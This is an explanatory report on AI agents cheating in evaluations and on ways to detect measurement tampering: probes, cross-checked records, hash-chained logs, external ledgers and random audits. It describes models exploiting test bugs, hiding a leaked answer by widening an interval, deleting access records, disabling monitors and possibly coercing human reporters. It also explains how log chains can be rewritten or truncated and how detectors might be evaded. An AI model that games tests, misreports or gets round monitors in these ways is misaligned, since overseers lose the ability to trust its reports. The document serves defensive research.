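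The internal-use figures have the opposite weakness, because they count only what Anthropic noticed. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version of Mythos Preview, but it warns that the rate may be higher in work where the model can more easily see that a cover-up is possible.

Constructed tests also give different results. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11 per cent of the time in CheatBench and 4.1 per cent of the time in Gray Swan's tests. Tests can have effects outside the test environment, too. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation in July 2026.

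### What cheating does to a measurement

Even when an evaluator catches an agent cheating, it may not be able to recover the result it wanted. METR (2026) had this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It was trying to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this doesn't measure how long the model can run continuously. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

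METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to expose information about a hidden set of tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect these rates.

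The way an evaluator scores cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 3 in 10 and the task is beyond the model's horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 in 10 and the task is within the horizon. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, the rate is 3 in 6 and the task is exactly at the horizon.

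METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol differed far more than that:

| How METR scored cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do and pushes the estimate far past the longest tasks in the suite, where METR doesn't consider its measurements reliable.

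Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time human work. The remaining runs may also overstate the model's ability if it tends to cheat on the tasks it finds hardest.

METR calls none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. An overseer whose own measurement fails may have to depend on information from the party it is checking.

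An undetected cheat counts as a success under all three methods. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if later models show far fewer faults, because those models may have learned to evade detection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

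### Falsification, error or a badly specified test

A bug in the restore test, a loophole in its design or a forged result can each put the same false pass in the log. The manager needs to know which one caused it, because he can repair a bug or close a loophole without concluding that the agent will deceive him elsewhere.

*Reward Hacking* describes an Anthropic evaluation in which Mythos Preview had to make some training code run faster. The model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, which greatly improved its score without making the code any faster. The timer worked correctly and the model forged nothing. Timing the whole program would have closed the loophole.

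One way to check whether a model misunderstood a rule is to state the rule plainly and run the task again. On the impossible coding tasks, an instruction not to cheat reduced Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 37.5 to 20.0 per cent. Unclear rules may explain some of the drop, though the instruction could also have discouraged a model that already understood the rules. Unclear rules can't easily explain the cheating that remained.

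The direction of the mistakes is also evidence. A faulty restore test should sometimes fail a good backup, so an innocent fault becomes less likely if every mistake over several months favours the agent. An innocent fault is still possible, because accidental faults can also err in only one direction. GitLab's e-mail alerts, for example, were broken by accident and only ever hid failures.

In another internal session, an earlier version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared. Instead of disclosing this, the model submitted the leaked figure and widened the confidence interval around it, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

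Anthropic also examined the model's internal features, patterns of activity that researchers associate with particular concepts. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features associated with avoiding suspicion became active as the model widened the interval. The session therefore appears to have begun as an accident and become a deception.

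Asking the agent is less reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and most would not admit it when asked. An admission is worth following up, as it was with the unverified equation, but a denial is only weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat.

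A forensic investigation can't always establish why agents deleted records. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that the firm Asymmetric Security investigated OpenAI agents that had collected data from 55 websites, then deleted access records or made them inaccessible. The firm couldn't tell whether the agents were covering their tracks or working within test constraints. The exact instructions for the exercise would help settle this, as would repeating it without those constraints. If the agents still deleted the records, the constraints would not explain the deletion.

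OpenAI similarly doesn't yet know whether the agents that disabled its monitors were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. One way to find out would be to count what else such agents remove. A merely careless agent should remove other parts of a program about as often as it removes comparable monitors.

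## Detecting tampering from what a model itself represents

A forged pass looks the same as an honest one in the restore log, but a language model given a full account of the night may process the two differently. To predict that the log will show a pass, the model may have to infer either that the copy succeeded or that the agent rewrote the test. Researchers hope to detect that difference in the model's internal calculations, so they don't have to rely on what an agent says when asked.

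The idea owes much to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people check on the diamond through a camera. If something interferes with the camera, they see a diamond whether or not it's there. The AI may have the information they lack, and the report is about how to train it to pass that information on.

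Rewarding correct answers isn't enough. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an explanation for general readers, gives the example of training a language model to say that nothing happens when you step on a crack, and that anyone who says otherwise is superstitious. The model might have learned to give this reply to every question, including one about sticking a fork in an electrical socket. More varied examples would rule that out. But in the vault, "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" are both right in every case that people can check, so training on those cases can't teach the model which one people meant.

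### Ranking passes without knowing which are real

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research turned this problem into a set of tasks in 2023. Each example consists of a text describing some events, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. The measurements always match the truth in the trusted set but may not in the untrusted set, where the true answers are withheld from the detection method during training. The method has to score real positives higher than fake positives.

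At the backup company, the trusted set might be the nights after which the engineer restored the whole database by hand and inspected it. All other nights would be untrusted.

The measure of success is the Real vs Fake AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake positive. A perfect detector gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a detector that gets less than 0.5 tends to rank fake positives above real ones.

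Suppose all tests passed on five nights. Three of the passes are real positives, because a usable backup exists, and the detector scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The other two are fake positives, because the passes were forged, and it scores them 0.6 and 0.3. There are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of a real and a fake positive. The real one scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

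AUROC doesn't account for how rare forgery is, which affects what share of the manager's investigations are false alarms. Suppose 10 passes in 1,000 are forged, and he investigates every night that scores below some cut-off. If the cut-off catches 9 of the forgeries and a tenth of the honest passes, he investigates 9 + 99 = 108 nights, and 11 in 12 of them are false alarms.

The overseer also has to choose the cut-off score that separates fake positives from real ones without knowing the true answers. On one dataset, Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores and treated the lower one as the fake positives. They aimed to miss 5 per cent of the fakes and missed 3.8 per cent with one method and 3.5 per cent with another. They expect this to be harder on real data, where different forms of tampering may produce several clusters of scores.

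### The four datasets

| Dataset | Text | Measurements | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault | The vault's shine, hardness and printed contents | The diamond is gone but all three checks pass |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan for reaching a profit target | What an auditor finds on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transactions | The AI misses the target but the auditor finds nothing wrong |
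| Text properties | A passage and a list of rules for rewriting it | Whether the new version has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The rule in question doesn't apply, but other rules add similar features |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, a solution and some tests | Whether each test passes | The solution is wrong but passes every test |

Roger and colleagues built the mismatches in these datasets by hand or had other language models generate them; no AI agent did any tampering. For the stories, GPT-4 wrote the plan, predicted what the auditor would find and decided whether the AI had really made the money.

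The function dataset is closest to everyday software work. One wrong solution should add two numbers but doubles the first instead. It passes because its tests only check 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. This resembles a restore test that loads a single table.

In some of the generated stories, the AI falsifies records and also tries to deceive a person. In one, it prepares a different synthetic voice for each of its invented customers in case the auditor calls them. This is still evidence tampering, because the AI misleads the auditor instead of frightening him, but the measurement it corrupts is a human judgement.

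Suspicious words alone won't identify the fake positives in these stories, because some of the AIs earn their money by hacking or forgery and still reach the target. In other stories, outside hackers try to make a success look like a failure.

### How a missing diamond passes three checks

The diamond programs are short enough to follow line by line. In one fake positive:

1. The vault starts with a diamond in it. A diamond has a shine of 5 and a hardness of 5.
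2. The protector puts a rock in front of the diamond. The rock also has a hardness of 5.
3. The protector rewrites the shine check so that it always returns 5, and rewrites the vault's printed description so that it always lists a diamond.
4. The robber takes the last item in the vault, which is the diamond.
5. The program runs the three checks, and all of them pass.

A similar program is a real positive. The protector adds a piece of shiny glass behind the diamond, the robber takes the glass, and the checks pass because the diamond is still there.

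Suppose the protector in the first program had forgotten to rewrite the shine check. A dull rock would have failed that check but passed the other two. The most successful detection method relies mainly on mixed results like this.

The final evaluation leaves out programs where the diamond is safe but at least one check would have passed without it. These programs make up half of the generated data. The published scores therefore don't show how a detector would treat a comparable agent, such as one that makes a good backup but also rigs the restore test so that it always passes.

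### How the detectors work

Most of the methods start from a language model that Roger and colleagues trained to predict the measurements from the text. These methods then add a probe, a simple classifier that adds up the numbers the model has computed by the end of the text, each multiplied by a learned weight. The model can be small; Roger and colleagues used one with 350 million parameters for the diamonds and one with 7 billion for the text properties.

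The simplest method is to fine-tune a model on the trusted set alone. The model learns to predict whether all the measurements will be positive, using only examples where this is the same as predicting the truth. If the truth is easier to learn than the behaviour of the measurements, the model may keep predicting the truth even when the measurements don't match it. A variant leaves the measurement predictor unchanged and trains only a new probe on the trusted set. Another baseline uses the measurement predictor's confidence, which might be higher when nothing unusual has happened.

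Probing for evidence of tampering uses botched attempts to help detect successful ones. The probe trains only on trusted examples and untrusted examples whose measurements disagree, and learns to tell the two groups apart. It then scores the untrusted examples where every measurement was positive, in the hope that botched and successful tampering look alike inside the model. For the backup agent, measurements might disagree on a night when the restore test passed but the file was only a few bytes long. Comparing such records is also a useful check on its own.

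Dirtiness probing doesn't need mixed results. The probe is trained to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, without labels showing which untrusted positives are fake, and most of them may well be real. The method relies on the fake positives being less like the trusted examples than the real ones are, so that the probe classifies them as untrusted with more confidence.

Probing after concept erasure first computes the difference between the model's average activations on untrusted examples that pass every measurement and on those that don't. It erases that direction from the activations, then trains a probe on the trusted set using what remains.

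A toy model with two numbers shows why this can work. Let *a* be 1 if all the tests pass, and *b* be 1 if the backup exists. An honest pass is then (1, 1), a forged pass is (1, 0) and an openly failed backup is (0, 0). Suppose four in five untrusted passes are honest, the same ratio as in the diamond training data. The average pass is (1, 0.8) and the average failure is (0, 0). Erasing the direction between them leaves only the combination

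*b* − 0.8*a*,

which is 0.2 for an honest pass, 0 for an open failure and −0.8 for a forged pass. From the trusted set, the probe learns that higher values go with success, and it therefore ranks forged passes last.

If forgeries were very rare, the 0.2 would shrink to almost zero, because the erasure would remove the truth along with the test results. This fits the results of Roger and colleagues, who varied the proportions in the diamond data and found that concept erasure beat the evidence and dirtiness probes when there were many fake positives relative to real ones.

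Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model. It uses all the examples to train the model to predict individual measurements, but it uses only trusted examples and untrusted ones with at least one negative measurement to train the model to predict whether all the measurements will be positive. This keeps examples that may contain successful tampering out of the training for the combined prediction. Ideally, that prediction will then depend on what the model represents about the diamond and not on signs of tampering.

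On the diamond data, exclusion fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.89. A version that wasn't trained on untrusted positives scored 0.90, so Roger and colleagues doubt that their explanation accounts for the result.

### What the 2023 experiments found

To estimate the best achievable score, Roger and colleagues also trained a ground-truth probe on the true answers, which a real overseer wouldn't have. They write in their results text that no other method came close to this probe on the diamond data, but in a summary table they say that four did.

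The AUROCs in their appendices are 0.93 for the evidence probe, 0.91 for dirtiness probing and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning. Since no AUROC can exceed 1, the ground-truth probe beat these methods by at most 0.07, 0.09 and 0.11. Those gaps are small compared with how far all three methods are above guessing, which scores 0.5. They look larger if you count mistakes. If the ground-truth probe scored 0.99, for example, the evidence probe would misrank seven times as many pairs. A manager who has to investigate the mistakes would have good reason to prefer the comparison by mistakes.

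On the generated stories, the ground-truth probe was almost perfect. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) cite a score of 0.86 for the 2023 evidence probe. (They give 0.95 for the diamonds, slightly above the appendix figure.) Dirtiness probing and concept erasure did somewhat worse, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Roger and colleagues conclude that some methods almost matched the ground-truth probe on both datasets, which seems too generous for the stories.

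Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5. Some feature correlated with success in the trusted stories must have been more common in the faked successes than in the real ones. The trusted stories were all in very simple English, while the untrusted ones could be long-winded or confusing, so a probe could easily have learned something other than whether a success was real.

Results were weaker on the other two datasets. On text properties, the evidence probe clearly beat the simple baselines but fell well short of the ground-truth probe. On function correctness, the baselines beat all the more elaborate methods, and even training on the true answers gave a poor detector. The models were also less accurate at predicting individual measurements on these datasets, scoring roughly 0.8, compared with 0.97 for the diamonds and 0.92 for the stories. If a model can't predict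 whether a program will pass its tests, it probably doesn't represent why the program passes.

The diamond detectors worked about as well on kinds of action absent from their training data, and also after Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and other common words with random letters. The detectors therefore seem to rely mostly on regularities in the programs and hardly at all on what the model had already learned about Python. Such regularities may not exist in the records of a real agent. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a blog post by the same researchers, describes the evidence probe as likely to be useful in practice but not robust.

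### Training two classifiers to disagree

In 2025, Daniels and colleagues returned to the diamonds and the stories with ACE, a method that addresses the original ambiguity. If two explanations fit all the trusted examples, ACE tries to learn both and keep them apart.

ACE trains two classifiers to give the right answers on the trusted set. On the untrusted set, it trains them to disagree, but only on a limited share of examples where they are already closest to disagreeing. Earlier methods of this type worked best if the two explanations were unrelated or always gave opposite answers, and neither condition holds for a backup agent that is honest on most nights.

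Suppose classifier A is learning to detect usable backups and classifier B is learning to predict test results. For Tuesday, A gives a 0.4 probability of yes and B gives 0.7. The chance that A outputs no and B outputs yes is (1 − 0.4) × 0.7 = 0.42. For Wednesday, they give 0.8 and 0.9, so the chance is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Tuesday is the better candidate for a forged pass, so ACE pushes A further towards no and B further towards yes on that example.

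In the tampering experiment, ACE didn't use the untrusted measurements. It scored within 0.01 of the evidence probe on the diamonds, and on the stories it scored below the evidence probe but well above the baselines. Daniels and colleagues suggest that it might help where an agent is sophisticated enough never to leave traces of a failed attempt, since it doesn't depend on mixed results.

| Method | Diamond in a vault | Generated stories |
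|---|---|---|
| Evidence probe, as Daniels and colleagues cite the 2023 result | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Evidence probe, 2025 rerun | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| ACE | Within 0.01 of the rerun | Below the rerun |

The old method scored much higher in the rerun, at 0.961 compared with 0.86 before. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in random starting values and the order of the data caused the change, but they can't rule out something more substantial, and they warn against comparing their scores directly with the earlier ones. If such small differences can change the score this much, neither score is much of a guide to how the method would do on new data.

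ACE also needs an estimate of how often the two explanations give different answers. Daniels and colleagues assumed at least 10 per cent, and about 10 per cent of the untrusted examples were fake positives. A company does not know this rate for its backup agent. If it sets the minimum too high, ACE will force the classifiers to disagree about nights without tampering. Daniels and colleagues propose a rule for inferring the minimum from the data, but they call it somewhat ad hoc.

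Records of real agents would make a more realistic test. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems. Some agents had instructions to misbehave, while others hacked their rewards unprompted. METR found the unprompted cases through unusual scores, keyword searches and manual review, so tampering that escaped all three would be missing from the labels. The transcripts don't include the agents' internal activity, so testing a probe on them would require running the text through a model first.

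Anthropic studied a working agent's internal representations when it examined how Mythos Preview disguised a leaked answer. The features it found are encouraging for the idea of detecting tampering this way, but a close study of particular sessions doesn't establish how often such features would distinguish a forged result from an honest one.

### Where the assumptions can fail

All the methods need a trusted set that is free of tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest collecting it while an AI is still imitating human demonstrations, before reinforcement learning makes its actions harder to follow. If a forged pass gets into the trusted set, the evidence probe learns to treat that form of tampering as normal. Even a clean set can mislead a detector if it differs from the untrusted set in ways unrelated to tampering. In the function dataset, no trusted program is longer than four lines, so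 a detector might learn to flag long programs.

The model must also represent the truth in a form that the method can find. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, will miss anything the model encodes in a more complicated way. The model may also not represent the truth at all. For example, it could predict whether a program will pass a given test by checking only the lines that the test runs, without working out whether the whole program is correct.

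A model can also represent what people will believe more prominently than what is true. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up by the same group, considers this very likely for models trained on human writing or on measurements that are often false. This is also why the group does not simply ask the model whether the diamond is there. Asking would work on at least some of these datasets, but in a case beyond human understanding, the model might answer with what people would think.

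Roger and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their results. The evidence probe failed on a variant of the stories in which the text stated whether the auditor would find signs of tampering. It had apparently learned to detect whether the overseer would notice tampering, rather than whether any had occurred.

The evidence probe depends on failed tampering attempts leaving traces. With two cameras on the vault, an AI that hacks only one produces footage that obviously doesn't match. A single pass or fail result has nothing to be compared with, so the backup company would need several measurements, such as the file's size, the number of customer records and the restore test. The probe also depends on mismatches being a sign of tampering. Programs often pass some tests and fail others because of an honest mistake, which may help to explain why the evidence probe did badly on function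 correctness. A disk fault could similarly make the backup measurements disagree when nobody has tampered with them.

Mismatches reveal tampering, so an agent under training has an incentive to stop producing them. The data could then contain many honest successes and complete forgeries, but hardly any botched attempts to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest having people stage partial tampering, or training a copy of the model to tamper in a safer environment. None of their experiments pressured an agent to evade the detector. The REALab agent that moved its blocks a little at a time suggests this is a serious omission.

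A commenter on the follow-up post made the same objection more generally, arguing that penalising detected tampering also trains an AI to avoid detection, and that a smart enough AI will eventually find evasion more rewarding than honesty. One of the researchers replied that tampering should differ clearly from honest work inside the model, so a fixed detector could continue to catch it. This is the main point of disagreement, and experiments on fixed datasets can't settle it.

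People disagree about how many jobs the approach suits. A reader of the *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* post argued that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do. The researchers are more optimistic and give the example of a power plant, where the worst failures, such as hacking the electricity meters instead of generating power, soon have concrete effects. Backups are probably more like the power plant. The researchers concede that research is harder to oversee this way if people can recognise good work only once the whole problem has been solved.

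### Could it detect a coerced report?

An engineer's report can be one of the measurements. The follow-up post lists threatening annotators, the people who label a model's work, as an example of measurement tampering, along with faking camera footage and disabling tests. If the backup agent frightens the engineer into reporting that all is well, the manager gets a fake positive, which he would want a detector to rank below an honest report.

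The existing datasets don't show whether a detector of tampering would also catch threats against the people who report it. The questions about the stories cover what the auditor will find, but not what he will dare to report. Researchers could write new stories that include threats and ask GPT-4 what the auditor tells the company. Getting the same kind of data from a real workplace would be much harder.

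For the trusted set, the manager could use reports from before the agent could contact the engineer. This would rule out threats from the agent, but the older reports might concern a different system or come from a less experienced engineer. He couldn't solve this by asking her which later reports she wrote freely, because someone who is afraid to report a failure may also be afraid to say she was pressured.

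Redundancy is also difficult to achieve, because a single threat to a team of three engineers could change all three reports at once. The manager might do better to compare an engineer's reports with the log. If the log records a failure that the engineer didn't report, the result is mixed, and a probe could learn from it. But the engineer may have been on holiday, or have thought the failure too minor to mention. Most such mismatches would probably be innocent, so the probe would learn to recognise these omissions rather than threats.

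The engineer may report a threat that fails, which can be excellent evidence, but a threat that succeeds may leave no report and so give a detector no result to score. Every example in the benchmark, by contrast, has a result for every measurement. The model can also only detect a threat that leaves some trace in its input, so it could pick up one made in the company's chat messages but not one made where nobody keeps a record.

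Even with a complete record, pressure is harder to distinguish from ordinary conversation than rewriting a test is from running it. The same commenter argued that manipulating a user lies on a continuum with the behaviour developers want, and that training against it may teach an AI to look less manipulative. For example, the backup agent might ask the engineer whether she is sure she wants to raise the matter again. The question could be a courtesy or a threat, and a probe trained on open threats might not distinguish the two.

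## Checking records against each other and protecting logs

A company can catch a forged pass without seeing inside the model by keeping several records that must agree if they are true, comparing them, and investigating any mismatch. Accountants do this when they match a firm's books against confirmations from its bank. A consistency check needs no training, unlike the evidence probe, which has to learn from inconsistent measurements.

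### Three records of one backup

Suppose the company's database has many files totaling 40 gigabytes (GB). The agent's log records how much it copied, and the storage provider's meter shows how much space the new backup uses. Each morning a script that the agent can't edit picks one file at random, restores it from the backup and compares it with the original. The table shows which pairs of records expose four kinds of falsification.

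| What the agent does | Log and meter | Log and restored file | Meter and restored file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies nothing but logs 40 GB | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Fills 40 GB with junk and logs a backup | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Copies nine files in ten and pads the gap with junk | Agree | Disagree one time in ten | Disagree one time in ten |
| Makes a good backup, plus a second copy that it doesn't log | Disagree | Agree | Agree |

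When the agent fills the space with junk, the log and the meter show nothing wrong, and only the restored file reveals the problem. The manager should therefore investigate any disagreement between the records instead of accepting what most of them show. Restoring one file will usually miss an agent that skips a tenth of the files, but restoring 22 files chosen at random would catch it about 90 per cent of the time.

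The unlogged second copy matters because it might be going to someone outside the company. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows auditing's distinction between occurrence, which means that recorded events happened, and completeness, which means that every event was recorded. Checking each log entry against the meter tests only occurrence, so finding the extra copy requires testing completeness by checking each change on the meter against the log.

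Zhao also shows that a mismatch between records can prove little. In a constructed example, an agent's signed log lists three e-mails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao classes the fourth e-mail as undecidable until another record shows who sent it. Zhao recommends choosing the records and the rule for judging them before anyone looks, to avoid arguing about such cases afterwards.

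### What independence is worth

Suppose each of three checks misses one failed backup in ten. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss the same failure with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose the agent has an administrator's password that lets it alter all three records, and that every miss happens because the agent used it. The checks then fail together with probability 0.1, so three checks are no more likely to catch the agent than one.

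In a more realistic, intermediate case, the password defeats all three checks after 5 per cent of failures, and each check's other misses are independent. All three then miss together with probability about 0.05, still fifty times what it would be if all misses were independent. A fourth check behind the same password would barely help. Moving one of the three to a system the password doesn't open would cut the probability to about 0.005, even if that check still missed one failure in ten.

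If a manager has several language models review the records, their reviews are not separate checks, because the models' mistakes overlap too much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in one collection of test results and 60 per cent in another. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered 98.4 per cent of questions correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Nobody was trying to fool the models in these tests, and an agent that finds wording to satisfy one reviewer may well satisfy the others.

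Asking the same model repeatedly has a similar limit. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) sampled five answers to each question from a model running on a user's device and withheld the answer when they disagreed. This nearly doubled accuracy on the questions the model did answer. But *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found that most model errors were consistent and so would pass this kind of check. Asking the backup agent five times whether the copy worked might reveal that it was guessing, but wouldn't expose a false claim it makes every time.

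### Making later changes visible

Comparing records is also useless if the agent can later edit them to agree. Tamper-evident logs are meant to reveal such edits. They go back to Haber and Stornetta (1991), who wanted to time-stamp digital documents so that nobody could feasibly back-date them. One of their solutions links documents with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string called a hash. Even a tiny change to the text produces a different hash, and finding two texts with the same hash is infeasible.

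*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, keeps its log as follows:

1. The system numbers each new entry.
2. It computes a hash from the previous entry's hash, the new number and the new content. In symbols, *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, entryₙ).
3. It stores this hash with the entry.
4. To check the log, a verifier recomputes every hash from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

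If the backup agent changes Tuesday's "fail" to "pass", Tuesday's hash no longer matches. If it recomputes Tuesday's hash as well, Wednesday's no longer matches, because the system calculated it from Tuesday's original hash. But an agent with full write access can recompute every later hash too, which produces a new chain with no mismatches. It can also delete the last few entries without causing a mismatch, since, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

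To catch this, someone else must keep the latest hash and the number of entries where the agent can't change them. A rewritten log won't reproduce that hash, and a shortened one will have too few entries. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) notes that the interval between these outside copies determines how much recent history could disappear without being detected immediately. A manager who copies the hash at eight each morning would protect last week's log, but the agent could still rewrite last night's entries before he arrives. For a nightly job, each entry needs to go to a separate machine as soon as it is written.

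That machine can use append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones. Other designs let the log's keeper prove that it has only added entries since an earlier version. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, does this with Merkle trees, which combine hashes in pairs until a single hash covers the whole log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built such a tree for a log of 80 million events. Proving that an event was in the log took 3 kilobytes of data, where a simple chain might need 800 megabytes. They stress that none of this works unless somebody examines the log, and that auditors must compare what they see in case the keeper shows them different histories.

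If someone outside the agent's control holds the hash, a check will reveal any later changes to the entries it covers. The hash can't restore a lost entry or correct a false one. If an agent records "pass" for an empty file, the chain is still valid, and a later check will show only that the false entry hasn't changed.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) protects entries written before an attacker captures the machine. A backup agent that keeps its own log controls it from the first entry, so there are no earlier entries to protect. A valid log can also be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-based recorder for AI agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal, and Zhao gives a short proof that signatures and chains can't guarantee it. If two months have identical signed logs, but in one of them the agent also did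 something forbidden and left it out, the log passes verification in both. No rule based only on the log can then correctly approve one month and reject the other.

### Keeping a record outside the agent's software

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit on coding agents. An agent's harness is the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, and it normally writes the only record of a run. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness, then made the harness omit a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

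The remedy from Dai and colleagues is a ledger outside the harness that logs the harness's traffic with the model, the processes it starts and the files it changes. Two checks compare the ledger with the harness's record, one for items missing from the record and the other for items missing from the ledger. They also asked models and people to spot altered records by reading them.

| Method | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
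|---|---|---|
| Most discerning model | 49% | 5% |
| Most suspicious model | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the ledger | 97% (64 of 66) | 0 of 84, by the reverse check |

The readers and the ledger worked on different sets of records, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. The other check correctly flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, because a widely used harness called SWE-agent had refused some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the refusals.

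The clean result is partly due to earlier practice. On a previous set of records, the reverse check wrongly flagged 37 of 115 with the exemptions chosen beforehand, and 1 after the researchers added more. A company with an unfamiliar log format can expect some false alarms at first. Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to get around them. All 35 of its fabrications that reused a genuine sentence got through. After a one-line repair, all 50 attempts in the next round were caught.

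The ledger can prove that a model claimed success without showing that the claim is true. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed failing test results to passes before the model or the ledger received them, so the ledger's copy of the messages contained the false passes too. The ledger had separately logged each test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and these codes exposed all 11 false passes. For the backup agent, the equivalent would be having the spare machine send the restore result straight to the ledger.

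Comparing an agent's final report with its recorded actions can also indicate how good the work is. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

### Audits an agent can't predict

If a restore test loaded the same table every night, an agent could learn which part of the backup it has to get right. Picking a file at random each morning prevents this but checks only a small part of the backup. In a random deep audit, the manager picks a night at random, restores the whole database and compares it with the originals. The manager should draw the date after the agent has finished, using a method the agent can't read or influence. Otherwise the agent could work carefully only on audit nights.

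Random audits are much more likely to catch frequent forgery than rare forgery. If the agent forges the records on one night in twenty and the manager audits one random night a week, he has a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one forgery within a year. If it forges the records on a single night all year, his chance is one in seven.

They may also deter. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) works out when a false report stops paying. Let *V* be the agent's gain if the report succeeds, *L* its loss if someone detects it, and *p* the chance of detection. If true and false reports take equal effort, lying doesn't pay when

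*p* ≥ *V* ÷ (*V* + *L*).

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, *p* must be at least 0.25. One audit a week gives only 0.14, so the manager would need two audits a week or a loss of 60. Raising the loss may not reduce violations, however. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses the paradox of penalties, in which an auditor who weighs the cost of each audit responds to a heavier penalty by auditing less, and the rate of violations stays the same. The manager can avoid this by fixing the audit rate in advance and keeping to it.

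An overseer should also not let an agent's own reports decide what to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that report how much each part of a question influenced their answer. An auditor can score such a report by changing one part of the question and seeing whether the answer changes. If the auditor mostly checks the parts that a model calls important, measurement noise lowers even an honest model's score, and the model can avoid this by calling every part unimportant.

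Zhang and colleagues calculated what a perfectly self-interested agent would do. When its reports guided the audits, it suppressed 36.9 per cent of the influences to zero. When they didn't, it reported everything truthfully. Using 10 per cent of the audit budget for checks that ignored the reports restored about 98 per cent truthful reporting. Five language models behaved similarly when given a table of the payoffs, but much less so when they had to work out the incentive from the rules. Such audits may therefore do little to deter current models, but would still find forgeries.

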